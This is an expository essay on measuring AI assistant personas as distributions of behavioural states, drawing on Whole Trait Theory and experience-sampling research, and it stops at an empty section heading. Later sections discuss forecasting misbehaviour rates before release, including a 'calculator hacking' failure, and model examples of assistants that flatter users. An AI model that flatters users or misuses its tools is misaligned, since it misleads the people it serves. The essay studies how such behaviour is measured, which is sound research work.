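# Measuring the stability of AI assistant personas as distributions of states

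## Traits, states and the persona of an AI assistant

The persona of an AI assistant is the character it shows in its replies, such as how warm or cautious it is and how readily it offers an opinion. Developers train for a particular persona, and researchers have begun to measure the result with methods from personality psychology. This is difficult because the persona shifts with the wording of a request, the situation and the length of the conversation. Personality psychologists have the same problem with people, and one of their solutions is to describe a trait by the distribution of a person's behaviour from moment to moment instead of by a single score.

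A user opens a new chat and asks, "What's your favorite programming language and why?" The assistant replies that it has no preferences. Another user asks the same model the same question after a coding session of several hours, and it names Python and praises its quick feedback. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark built around such contrasts, though its measured comparison used an equally long conversation of meaningless filler instead of an empty chat.

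It seems more sensible to treat both replies as samples of the assistant's character, and to look for a description that covers both, than to choose one as the real character. The cautious reply is presumably closer to what the developer trained for, but a programmer who works with the assistant all day will mostly see the later kind. I would not rely, when measuring a chat model, on the common idea that long acquaintance brings out the real person. A person who opens up after several hours has dropped some restraint, whereas the model has received much more text, which doesn't make its later replies any truer to its character. Ding and colleagues compare only the observable manner of the replies and do not assume that the model has a lasting self.

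### Traits, states and rating scales

Psychologists distinguish between traits and states. A trait is a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that holds over long periods and across many situations. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) explain in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* that a state has the same content but lasts for less time. For example, a woman who says little at the office and talks all evening with her friends is in a state of low sociability at work and high sociability in the evening. We describe a trait when we say that she is fairly sociable on the whole, or that her sociability varies more than most people's. *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* uses much the same example to show a weakness of questionnaires. If she has to give one rating of how sociable she is, she must compromise between the office and the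 evening.

A state is the level of a characteristic, such as warmth, that an AI assistant shows in a single reply or other stretch of behaviour. A trait is what stays stable across many such stretches. Whole Trait Theory, a framework from personality psychology, treats the trait as the distribution of these states.

Researchers must separately choose which characteristics to measure. Most personality research uses the Big Five: openness to experience (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (self-control and diligence), extraversion, agreeableness (kindness and willingness to cooperate) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Some questionnaires reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability. Psychologists identified the five by looking at which descriptions go together. For example, people who call someone hard-working also tend to call that person prepared,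 and seldom messy, so all three words relate to conscientiousness. Each trait is a continuous scale, so people have more or less of it rather than falling into types.

Psychologists usually measure personality traits with rating-scale questionnaires. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of short statements, called items. Its sample questionnaire has fifty items, ten for each of the Big Five traits. Respondents rate how accurately each item describes them, from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate"). The extraversion item "Am the life of the party" is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement raises the extraversion score. "Don't talk a lot" also measures extraversion but is reverse-keyed, because agreement indicates low extraversion. The scorer therefore subtracts the answer from six, so a 5 becomes a 1.

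Mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items guards against people who agree with everything. IPIP's ten extraversion items include five of each. Someone who answers 5 to every item gets five 5s and, after the reversal, five 1s, for an average of 3. Without the reversed items, the same person would look like an extreme extravert. Response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. Balanced keying stops this bias from inflating the average, but careless answers remain uninformative, even though the resulting 3 looks like the score of a moderately outgoing person.

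Reverse-keyed items can make sensible answers look contradictory. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025) points out that a person of average height can reasonably disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". A scorer can distinguish such apparent contradictions from real ones only by looking at the answers to individual items, not the total score.

The instructions also pose a problem when the respondent is not a person. Under IPIP's wording, respondents describe themselves as they generally are now, in comparison with others they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. A person can draw on memories of many occasions, but a chat model has no sex or age, and unless the product includes a memory feature, it has no record of its other conversations. It will still produce fifty ratings, but it is not obvious what they describe.

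### How a chat model produces a reply

An AI assistant in a chat window runs on a large language model. Training sets the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which for Claude are roughly three and a half English characters each, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

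Developers usually train such a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Continuing a novel or a forum thread well requires some understanding of the people in it, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the model therefore learns to simulate many characters. To use the model as an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next turn.

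Post-training then adjusts the weights so that those turns come out the way the developers want. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), this can include fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning with rewards from a second model that has learned from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave.

All this produces the default assistant persona, the helpful character that appears when nobody has asked for a different one. A developer can also assign a role, usually through a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Guidance from the University of Virginia describes the system prompt as setting tone, role or safety constraints for the whole conversation. The same weights can therefore produce a terse legal researcher or a pirate.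 "Assistant persona" covers both the default character and an assigned one, but departures from the two mean different things. A model told to play a pirate has failed to keep its role if it starts talking like a helpful consultant. If it starts talking like a pirate without being asked, it has left the default character its developer trained.

Marks and colleagues also separate the Assistant, as a character, from the language model that generates its lines and from the complete system that a company deploys. They compare the model to an author. On that view, one can discuss the Assistant's preferences or temper as one would a fictional character's, without attributing preferences to the model. They are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether the model has some agency of its own outside the Assistant persona. A rater can still score a reply for warmth without deciding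 what, if anything, the warmth reflects in the model. The score is evidence about the persona, and claims about the model need further argument.

The model's context is everything it has received before it replies: the system prompt, the conversation so far and the current request. The context window is the maximum length of this text. In the programming case, the weights are the same in both conversations, so any systematic difference between the two replies must come from the context, which after a long coding session contains hours of requests, code and earlier replies.

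Chance also makes replies differ. The software does not always take the most probable token; it usually draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point, one that begins a disclaimer, with probability 0.8, and one that begins an opinion, with probability 0.2. At temperature 1 the software draws with exactly those odds. For any other positive temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

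new probability of token i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

The probability of the disclaimer rises to about 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at T = 2. The effect can extend well beyond one word, because each later token depends on the ones before it. A reply that happens to open with "Python" is likely to defend Python.

Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove randomness from a model's outputs. The model should then pick the most likely token every time, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Testers also cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error when a request sets it to anything but the default value.

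Differences between replies to an identical context are sampling noise when they come from this random choice of tokens. Because of this noise, we can't tell from the two replies about programming languages, one from each conversation, how much of the contrast came from the coding session and how much from chance. A tester has to draw several replies from each context and check whether the difference between the contexts is large compared with the differences within them.

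### What an average score leaves out

Personality researchers commonly treat a trait as a person's average level of behaviour over time, as *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* notes. An average is good enough for many purposes. For example, a company that wants the friendlier of two models for its help desk could reasonably compare their mean warmth.

However, the average is a poor guide to what any one user will encounter. If raters score the warmth of replies from 1 to 5, assistant A might score 4 every time, while assistant B scores 4 on 99 replies out of 100 and 1 on the other. Their means would be 4.00 and 3.97, a difference that most tests would miss and most readers would ignore. But if B produces a million replies a day, 10,000 of them will be cold, and the warmth of the rest won't help a user in distress who receives one.

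The problem is worse if the cold replies are concentrated in one kind of conversation. If they all fall in conversations about bereavement, and those conversations account for two per cent of B's replies, then half of the replies to bereaved users are cold, although the overall mean is still 3.97. Lu and colleagues are concerned with roughly this kind of slip, in which a model's behaviour turns harmful or bizarre, unlike its usual persona. To find such slips, a developer has to look at the low end of the distribution and the contexts that produce it.

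Another weakness of averages is that they depend on the mix of occasions sampled. If an assistant is brisk in coding work and gentle in personal conversations, its mean warmth falls when the tester adds more coding questions, even though its behaviour in each setting is unchanged. Two laboratories using different mixes could therefore report different personalities for the same model, even if both calculated their averages correctly.

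### Variation, measurement and steering

It helps to keep three questions apart here, since an answer to one can easily pass for an answer to another.

To measure how much the persona's behaviour varies, researchers can collect many replies, both in different contexts and repeatedly in the same one. Some variation is desirable, since a good doctor speaks differently to a colleague and to a frightened patient, and most people would want an assistant to adapt in the same way. The important distinction is between differences that follow sensibly from the situation and those that come from chance or from irrelevant features of the wording.

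Steady scores do not show that a questionnaire measures the persona. A model that answers "Very Accurate" to every item will score 3 for extraversion on every test, but that score does not measure its extraversion. Post-training could also produce a model that always disclaims preferences when asked about them directly, yet recommends Python in every project it works on. Its answers to the direct question would be stable but a poor guide to what it recommends. Conversely, if scores change a lot when a tester rewords the items, the persona may be unstable, or the questionnaire may be unsuited to a language model.

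Steering is any deliberate change to a persona. Developers can steer a model with a prompt, which changes the context but not the weights. They can also intervene on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Lu and colleagues do this by adding a vector, which shifts the activations a set distance in a chosen direction. Finally, developers can train the model further, which changes the weights. A natural guess is that training has the most lasting effect and a prompt the least, but this needs to be checked across many contexts.

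Checking the effect of steering depends on the other two questions. A higher questionnaire score after steering matters little unless the score tracks how the model behaves elsewhere. A change in a single reply counts only if it is larger than the ordinary difference between two unsteered replies. Even a real rise in the average can reflect different changes in the replies. Suppose a developer adds the instruction "be warm" to assistant B's system prompt and the mean rises by half a point. The bereaved users may now be getting kinder replies, or the replies that scored 4 may have become more effusive while the ones that scored 1 are as cold as before.

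## How personality science came to treat traits as distributions

Psychologists began to describe traits as distributions after the person-situation debate, a long argument over whether people have traits. It began with Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* (1968), which reviewed studies of the same people in more than one situation, including Hartshorne and May's research from the 1920s on deceit in children. If talkativeness is a trait, the person who talks most at a party should also be among the most talkative in a seminar, even if everyone talks less there. Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) reports that Mischel consistently found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4 between behaviour in one situation and another. At .3, the differences between people in one setting account for only 9 per cent of the variance in the other. Some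 psychologists concluded that the immediate situation determines most behaviour and that traits do not exist.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single observation is a poor sample of anyone's behaviour. How much a person talks on one evening depends on the company, the topic and how tired they are, and such accidents tend to cancel out over many occasions. The Spearman-Brown formula, an older result about the length of tests, gives the size of the gain. If behaviour on two single occasions correlates at r across people, then two averages, each over k occasions, correlate at

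r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula assumes the occasions are interchangeable. With r = .3, averages over 10 occasions correlate at .81 and averages over 30 at .93. Mischel's low correlations are therefore compatible with very stable differences in how people behave on average.

Epstein's argument doesn't refute Mischel's, though. Knowing who talks most over a month helps only a little in predicting who will talk tonight. Averaging also discards any link between the situation and the behaviour, and Mischel thought personality lay in this link. He and Yuichi Shoda argued that people have stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". *The Shape of Emotion Regulation* (Blanke, 2020) gives the example of one person who is talkative among friends but not among strangers, and another who is talkative with both.

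Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) looked for such patterns in children at a summer camp. Observers recorded how each child reacted when, for instance, another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be about equally aggressive overall but respond aggressively to different events, and many children's patterns recurred over the summer. On this view, a child who is aggressive only towards adults is behaving consistently, although the same child would appear inconsistent if consistency were measured by the correlation between situations.

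### Sampling states in daily life

Neither side had good figures on how much a typical person varies in ordinary life. Experience sampling supplies them by prompting people several times a day to report what they are doing or feeling, so they don't have to summarise weeks of behaviour from memory. *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (Fleeson, 2001) used the method in three studies of two to three weeks of everyday life.

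In studies of this kind, participants carry a handheld device and rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, which covers much of what the Big Five calls openness. After a few weeks, each participant has a frequency distribution for every trait, showing how many times they acted at each level. Fleeson called this a density distribution of states.

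The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. The standard deviation of one person's reports was close to that of all the reports pooled together, and larger than that of people's averages. It was also about as large as the variation in the same people's happiness and distress, which most of us think of as passing states. To that extent the results support Mischel, because knowing that someone is extraverted is a poor guide to how they are acting at a given moment.

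Fleeson then split each person's reports into two halves, described the distribution in each half and correlated the results across people. Individual differences in the mean were almost perfectly stable, and the 2004 article puts the typical correlation between one week's averages and another's at about .9. The amount of variability was a stable individual difference too. So were the skew, which describes how far the distribution leans to one side, and the kurtosis, which describes how much of it lies in the tails. For n reports x_i with mean m and standard deviation s, these are

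skew = (1/n) × Σ ((x_i − m) / s)³

kurtosis = (1/n) × Σ ((x_i − m) / s)⁴

Skew and kurtosis are calculated from cubes and fourth powers, which give great weight to a few extreme reports, so it takes many reports to estimate either one well. With 35 reports from someone whose states follow a bell curve, the estimated skew will typically be off by about 0.4 and the kurtosis by about 0.8. It seems wise to rely first on the stability of the mean, then on that of the spread, and to be more cautious about the shape of the tails.

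Later figures fit that ordering. *How Do Personality Traits Manifest in Daily Life of Older Adults?* compared one week with the next. For neurotic, extraverted and open experiences, the correlations between weekly means were .96, .95 and .93, and those between weekly standard deviations were .69, .82 and .67. A person's spread is thus fairly stable, though less so than their average.

Fleeson also found that extraversion changed with the time of day and the number of other people present, and that some participants responded to these cues much more than others. Those who responded more had wider distributions of extraversion, which is good evidence that at least part of the spread is a reaction to circumstances. People whose distribution was skewed on one trait also tended to have the same skew on others. This might reflect their personalities, but a habit of using the rating scale in a particular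 way, whatever the question, would produce the same pattern.

### How much of the variance lies within people

Researchers now usually report these results as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the variance between people divided by the total variance. It is also the expected correlation, across people, between two randomly chosen reports from the same person. Bauditz and colleagues cite a range of .18 to .33 for Big Five states, which means that 67 to 82 per cent of the variance is within people. Extraversion changes most from moment to moment, while agreeableness is comparatively stable.

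These low figures are consistent with the very stable averages, which come from the same data. Five reports a day for a week make 35. If r in the Spearman-Brown formula is between .18 and .33, the averages for two such weeks should correlate at between .88 and .95, a range that includes Fleeson's .9. Modest differences between people and plenty of reports are therefore enough to produce the .9, so it isn't evidence of a strong force for stability that the single reports missed.

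An ICC also depends on whom researchers sample and what they ask. Among the older adults, between-person differences accounted for .54 to .67 of the variance in experiences, well above the range that Bauditz and colleagues cite. For behaviours, the share ran from .31, which is inside that range, to .55. *What Predicts Within-Person Variance in Applied Psychology Constructs?* analysed more than a million observations from 222 studies and found that the split between within-person and between-person variance depended on the kind of characteristic and on how researchers studied it. Because the ICC compares variation within people with differences between them, it will be lower in a sample of very similar people, even if each of them behaves as steadily as anyone else.

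### Questionnaires and outside observers

Experience sampling takes weeks and a questionnaire takes minutes, so predicting the distribution from a questionnaire would save time. Fleeson and Gallagher (2009) combined 15 experience-sampling studies, run over eight years, that included more than 20,000 reports of behaviour. Participants' scores on an ordinary personality questionnaire, filled in beforehand, correlated at .42 to .56 with their average states, and at nearly .60 in the most strictly selected studies.

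The questionnaire predicted single moments much less well than averages. For extraversion, it correlated at .42 with the average state but at only .18 with any one state. This gap is about the size expected in theory, where the correlation with a single state equals the correlation with the long-run average multiplied by the square root of the ICC. Dividing .18 by .42 gives .43, and squaring that gives an ICC of about .18. This is at the bottom of the range that Bauditz and colleagues cite, as expected for extraversion, the most changeable of the five traits.

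All these results came from people's reports about themselves in surroundings they had partly chosen, so there are two other possible explanations. A bartender and a librarian might have stable averages because each works the same job every day. People might also only imagine that they vary so much.

*Trait enactments as density distributions* (Fleeson and Law, 2015) tested whether people's trait distributions are stable only because they choose their surroundings, and whether the variation in their behavior exists only in their self-perception. In the laboratory, 97 people each attended 20 one-hour sessions, and 183 observers rated their behavior. The parameters of the distributions still correlated at about .80, although participants could no longer choose their surroundings. Most of the variability in the observers' ratings was within people, which makes it hard to maintain that they only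 perceive themselves as varying. Observers make mistakes too, so the study does not settle exactly how much people vary.

### The two halves of Whole Trait Theory

If both camps were right about the facts, a theory of traits must account for both sets of facts. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole Trait Theory*, propose that a trait has two parts. The descriptive part is the density distribution of a person's states, and the explanatory part is the social-cognitive mechanisms that produce those states, such as goals, beliefs and interpretations of events. A teacher may be stern in class because she wants order and takes whispering as disrespect, but relaxed in the staff room because neither applies there. Her distribution shows how often she is stern, and her goals and interpretations are supposed to explain when and why.

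The theory needs the explanatory half because a distribution leaves out which behaviour goes with which situation. Suppose Ana is warm with customers and curt with colleagues, while Ben does the opposite. If each spends half the day with each group, their distributions of warmth can have the same mean, spread, skew and kurtosis. Their colleagues would still describe them very differently, and users would describe two chat models that differed in this way very differently too. Mischel and Shoda's patterns contain the missing information, which researchers can recover by recording the situation alongside each state or by computing a separate distribution for each kind of situation.

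How often people show a trait also depends on whether situations give them the opportunity. Wagner and Gander (2024), in *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, asked 199 people to report daily for two weeks on 24 positively valued characteristics, such as kindness and bravery. People can show some of these, such as zest, almost anywhere, but they can forgive only when someone has given offence. This difference helped to predict how much each characteristic varied within people and how closely the average daily report matched an ordinary questionnaire. A low forgiveness score from two weeks without offences is weak evidence of how forgiving a person is, and averaging over more such days doesn't make it stronger.

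Evidence for the explanatory half is harder to interpret. Bauditz and colleagues distinguish the situations people meet from how they interpret them. Everyday data mix the two, since someone who reports many stressful moments may have a harder life or may see threats where others don't. The researchers therefore had 189 people take part in six weekly online group discussions with a standard procedure, which kept the situation nearly constant. A second study followed 1,596 people through their daily lives. Both studies found small to medium associations between people's states and how they perceived the situation. In daily life, some of these associations grew, shrank or reversed depending on whom people were with, where they were and what they were doing.

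The laboratory result suggests that interpretation matters even when everyone faces much the same events. But participants rated both their own state and the situation, so a bad mood could have affected both ratings without either causing the other. Other research on the theory has focused on goals. McCabe and Fleeson (2016), for example, treat extraverted or conscientious behaviour as a means to people's current goals. That idea fits the wide distributions well, since someone may be trying to make friends at noon and to finish a report three hours later. However, goals are difficult to observe, and a researcher can find one to fit almost any behaviour. The evidence therefore supports the theory's description of traits more firmly than its explanation of them.

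### Measurement error and the limits of the scale

The within-person variance in an ICC includes measurement error. People misread items, tap the wrong number and interpret "talkative" a little differently from one day to the next. State questionnaires are especially prone to this error because they have to be short. *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* tested daily scales of 10 and 20 items in three samples totaling 1,041 people. The five expected factors appeared both between and within people, which supports the content of the scales, but the scores had low reliability.

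An ICC of .25 means that a quarter of the variance lies between people and three quarters within them. If a third of the within-person variance is error, removing it leaves a quarter of the original variance between people and half within them, which raises the ICC to .33. Error would have to make up two thirds of the within-person variance for the remaining variance to be split equally, which is possible with very short scales.

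Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difficulty in *How Stable, Really?*, for which they prompted two students up to 24 times a day for about a week. On a scale from 1 to 100, one student's ratings had an average standard deviation of 12.8 for personality and 9.3 for mood, and the other's had 14.4 and 13.2. The higher figures for personality may partly reflect measurement error, because longer scales average out more of it. The personality inventory had only two items per trait, while each mood scale combined nine or ten adjectives.

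Defenders of the distribution view can point out that extraversion in Fleeson's studies rose and fell with the number of people in the room, which error would not do. Outside observers also saw people vary. The stability of each person's spread is weaker evidence, because a careless respondent will be careless in both halves of a study and so show a similar spread in each. Latent state-trait theory, a family of statistical models, addresses the question more directly by estimating error separately from real change between occasions.

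A different problem arises because rating scales have ends. A person whose average is close to the top of the scale has little room above it, and can go far below it only rarely without pulling the average down. On a scale from a to b, the largest variance that a person with mean m can have is

maximum variance = (m − a) × (b − m)

People reach the maximum standard deviation for their mean only if all their answers are at the two ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, that maximum is 3 for a mean of 4, 2.24 for a mean of 6 and 1.08 for a mean of 6.8. When the mean is at either end of the scale, the standard deviation must be 0, so it adds no information. In the study of older adults, at least one person averaged 0 for neurotic experiences, the bottom of the scale, and so must have answered 0 every time.

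People whose average rating is near either end of a scale have little room to vary, which may explain some apparent findings about variability. Gori and colleagues note that in Fleeson and Gallagher's data, people with higher emotional stability varied less in it. If most people rate themselves as fairly stable, the ceiling alone could produce that correlation. A ceiling would not explain the result for intellect, where people with higher levels varied more. Psychologists had long associated neuroticism with more changeable negative emotions, but calm people report almost no negative emotion most of the time, so their ratings sit at the bottom of the scale. When Kalokerinos and colleagues (2020) accounted for differences in average negative emotion, little of the association between neuroticism and variability remained.

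Mestdagh and colleagues (2018) proposed dividing a person's standard deviation by the largest one possible at that person's mean. On a 1-to-7 scale, someone with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.2 then scores .40, and so does someone with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.9, although the first person's raw standard deviation is a third larger. The correction is not obviously right in every case. If the second person really is warm on nearly every occasion, they vary less in the way that matters to the people around them, even though the scale also left them less room to vary. It makes sense to report the mean and the raw standard deviation together, and to use the corrected figure to test whether variability adds information beyond the mean.

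### What averaged states add to a questionnaire

If a trait is a distribution of states, the average of many states should measure its centre better than a questionnaire answered once from memory. Finnigan and Vazire (2018) tested this, reasoning that a better measure should agree more closely with reports from people who know the person. In two samples, people's average self-reported states correlated with these reports, but less strongly than ordinary questionnaires did, and they did not significantly predict the reports once the questionnaire was taken into account. Breil and colleagues later found the same in five studies with 806 people.

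That result casts doubt on the idea that weeks of sampling must bring us closer to what a person is really like, but it doesn't show that the two methods measure the same thing. *Is a Trait Really the Mean of States?* reports correlations of only .39 to .64 between questionnaire scores and average states. Measurement error lowers such correlations, but if the two measures had reliabilities of .8 and .9, they could still correlate at up to .85. The gap between a person's two scores also predicted how they felt, in line with self-discrepancy theory, which links distress to mismatches between different views of oneself. A questionnaire may capture a person's idea of themselves as well as their behaviour.

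Using friends' and relatives' ratings as the standard favours the questionnaire to some extent, because both measure general impressions, and the friends and relatives formed theirs over years. Friends may also have based part of their impression on how the person talks about themselves. A record of what somebody did at 20 particular moments last week has neither advantage.

In one of Breil and colleagues' studies, peers reported the momentary states instead of the participants. Averages of those peer reports did predict the general outside reports beyond what the questionnaire could. This suggests that the weakness in Finnigan and Vazire's data came from relying on people's own accounts, and that averaging over moments works better when someone else does the rating. However, the evidence comes from a single study, and peers may agree with other people who know the participant for reasons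 other than accuracy.

Both tests also deal only with averages, so neither bears on what the spread of the sampled states might add to a questionnaire.

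## Defining the distribution for an AI assistant

When psychologists sample a person's states in daily life, the method largely defines the distribution, because the states all belong to that person and the situations occur in their natural proportions. With an AI assistant, the tester has to decide what the distribution belongs to, what counts as a state, which contexts to include and how much weight to give each one. These decisions can change what character the same model appears to have.

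### The unit

The unit is the thing to which we ascribe the persona. Philosophers debate the related question of which entity would have the mind if language models had minds. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the main candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. The model is the abstract function defined by the weights and the architecture, and a physical instance is a piece of hardware running it. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. A thread is the whole conversation, even if the product switches between models during it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours entities tied to threads, while Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance and two variants that also take the persona into account.

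To describe a disposition, we need a unit that takes part in many conversations, as the weights do. Virtual instances and threads may be good candidates for minds, but each lasts for only one conversation, so a tester can't observe how it behaves across many. Hardware is a poor unit because successive messages in one conversation can go to servers in different states, and one chip can process many conversations at once.

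Weights alone define too broad a distribution. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers objects to treating the model as the individual partly because its behaviour varies too wildly across contexts to be described coherently. The same weights can produce a legal researcher persona and a pirate persona, and a distribution that pooled them would describe neither. For most purposes, the sensible unit is a set of weights with a fixed system prompt, tools and sampling settings, such as temperature. Because the system prompt is part of the context, fixing it means that the tester considers only contexts that begin with it.

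Tools belong in the unit because they change what the same weights do. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how much autonomy Claude had in making decisions. Among conversations on the Sonnet model, those in Claude Code, a programming tool, scored 0.26 points higher than those in the company's chat and office products. Part of this gap presumably comes from users delegating more in a tool built for delegation, but the gap is still a good reason not to pool data from these products under the model's name.

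A brand name does not define the unit to measure either, since the name "Claude" stays the same when the weights change. Loi (2026) asks in *This Is So Claude!* what people recognise when they call a reply typical of Claude, and would require any test of this recognition to specify the model version or product family sampled. If a tester pools two versions, a difference between them will look like instability in one assistant.

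### The state

The simplest state is a rating of one reply, such as its warmth from 1 to 5. Testers can also rate a longer stretch of conversation. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave language models prompts such as "You are a highly extroverted person" and placed them in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. A second language model, instructed to act as an expert psychologist, rated each whole conversation on the Big Five. Rating whole conversations takes less work than rating every reply, but it can hide one cold reply among many warm ones.

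The information given to the rater also matters. Han and colleagues told the judge model which task it was rating, and its ratings differed most clearly between high-trait and low-trait prompts in the small talk and the artwork task. A text classifier that received only the words of each utterance also showed clear differences in the small talk, but much weaker ones in the artwork task. The two methods differed in more than their access to the context, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain, but a tester's conclusion about the artwork task would have depended on which method they used.

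A rater who knows that a conversation is a refund dispute may score a firm, civil reply as warm *for a dispute*, which removes some of the variation between situations from the ratings. To measure how much the assistant changes between situations, the rater should apply the same standard in all of them. Judging whether those changes are appropriate is a separate task, and the rater needs to know the situation to do it.

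### The contexts and their weights

With the unit and the state fixed, the distribution over a chosen range of contexts is

P(s | M) = Σ_c w(c) × p(s | M, c)

M is the unit, s is a level of the state, and c is a context. p(s | M, c) is the probability that M shows level s in context c, which a tester can estimate by generating many replies to that context. The weight w(c) is context c's share of the total, and the weights add up to one. If the state has only two levels, such as "flatters the user" and "doesn't", the distribution reduces to one rate.

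Because the result depends on w as well as on M, an assistant's average can shift with ordinary changes in use. According to Anthropic's June report, personal use made up about 35 per cent of Claude conversations in its chat and office products on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends. Suppose an assistant's warmth always averages 4 in personal conversations and 3 in all others. Its overall mean is then 3.35 on weekdays and almost 3.5 at weekends. The assistant therefore has a single distribution of warmth only for a specified range of use.

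Even a distribution defined as "ordinary use" needs a date, because usage changes. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai between November and February. The definition also needs a unit of counting. Counting by conversation gives a long coding session the same weight as a request for a recipe, while counting by reply may give it fifty times the weight.

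A tester can sample real conversations at random instead of listing every context and assigning it a weight, because the sample already contains contexts in the right proportions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked user messages at random from recent conversations, kept each conversation through that message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

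They compared these forecasts with results on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. In 13 comparable cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Forecasts from the random sample got the direction right in 12 of them, while those from the difficult prompts did so in 7, about as well as chance. Difficult prompts are useful for finding out what a model might do under pressure, but they overrepresent rare contexts. For GPT-5.4, however, the random sample's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates barely changed.

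The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a superficial web search as if the search tool were a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools, and estimated that with a perfect environment no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. In this case, getting the unit right mattered more than having perfectly current weights.

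Weights can also differ too much from current use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to longer tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks, and reweighting cannot show how a model behaves in contexts that were never sampled.

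Since different readers care about different uses, it makes sense to publish results for each kind of context along with the weights. A hospital could then apply its own weights and calculate the distribution its patients would encounter.

### Mean, spread, shape and tail

Suppose that several raters judge how much each reply flatters the user, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), that the reply's score is the average of their ratings, and that a developer wants to avoid scores above 3.5. The scores of assistants A and B both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 2.0, but A's standard deviation is 0.3 and B's is 0.8.

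A score of 3.5 is five standard deviations above the mean for A but fewer than two for B. About 3 in 10 million of A's replies exceed that score, compared with about 3 in 100 of B's. Comparing only the means would miss this difference of roughly a hundred thousand times.

Assistant C averages 1.9 in 95 per cent of contexts and 3.9 in the other 5 per cent, perhaps when users share their own poetry. Its overall mean is also 2.0, because 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 3.9 = 2.0. If its standard deviation within each group of contexts is 0.3, its overall variance is

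0.3² + 0.95 × 0.05 × (3.9 − 1.9)² = 0.28

and its overall standard deviation is 0.53.

| Assistant | Mean | Standard deviation | Replies above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.30 | about 3 in 10 million |
| B | 2.0 | 0.80 | about 3 in 100 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.53 | about 4.5 in 100 |

C's scores vary less than B's overall, but C flatters heavily more often. A normal curve with C's mean and standard deviation would put about 0.2 per cent of its replies above 3.5, roughly a twentieth of the true figure. C's skew of about 2.3 shows the poor fit, since a normal curve has a skew of 0. A normal curve also fits B poorly, because it would put about a tenth of B's scores below 1, the lowest possible score.

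A report should therefore give the mean for the typical reply, the standard deviation for how much replies differ, and a description of the distribution's shape, ideally a plot. It should also include a direct count of replies in the tail. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one event that occurs at rate p, a tester needs about 3/p replies, which is about 100 for B and about 10 million for A. With fewer replies, the figure for A is an extrapolation from the normal curve, and the example of C shows that such an extrapolation can be badly wrong.

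Two assistants can match on all four figures and still differ in practice, like Ana and Ben, who were warm to different people. For example, an assistant D could have the same overall distribution as C, but give flattering replies by chance in 5 per cent of cases, whatever the topic. A user who regenerates a flattering reply from D will usually get a more sober one, while a poet who regenerates one from C will probably be flattered again.

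The distribution of states also differs from the one in Marks and colleagues' persona selection model. They suggest that training leaves a model with a distribution over possible *characters* for the Assistant, which the context then narrows. For example, a prompt full of dialogues in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests is strong evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. The ratings are consistent with C's poetry readers meeting a different character, but also with the same character being more lenient with poets.

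### Where the comparison with people holds and fails

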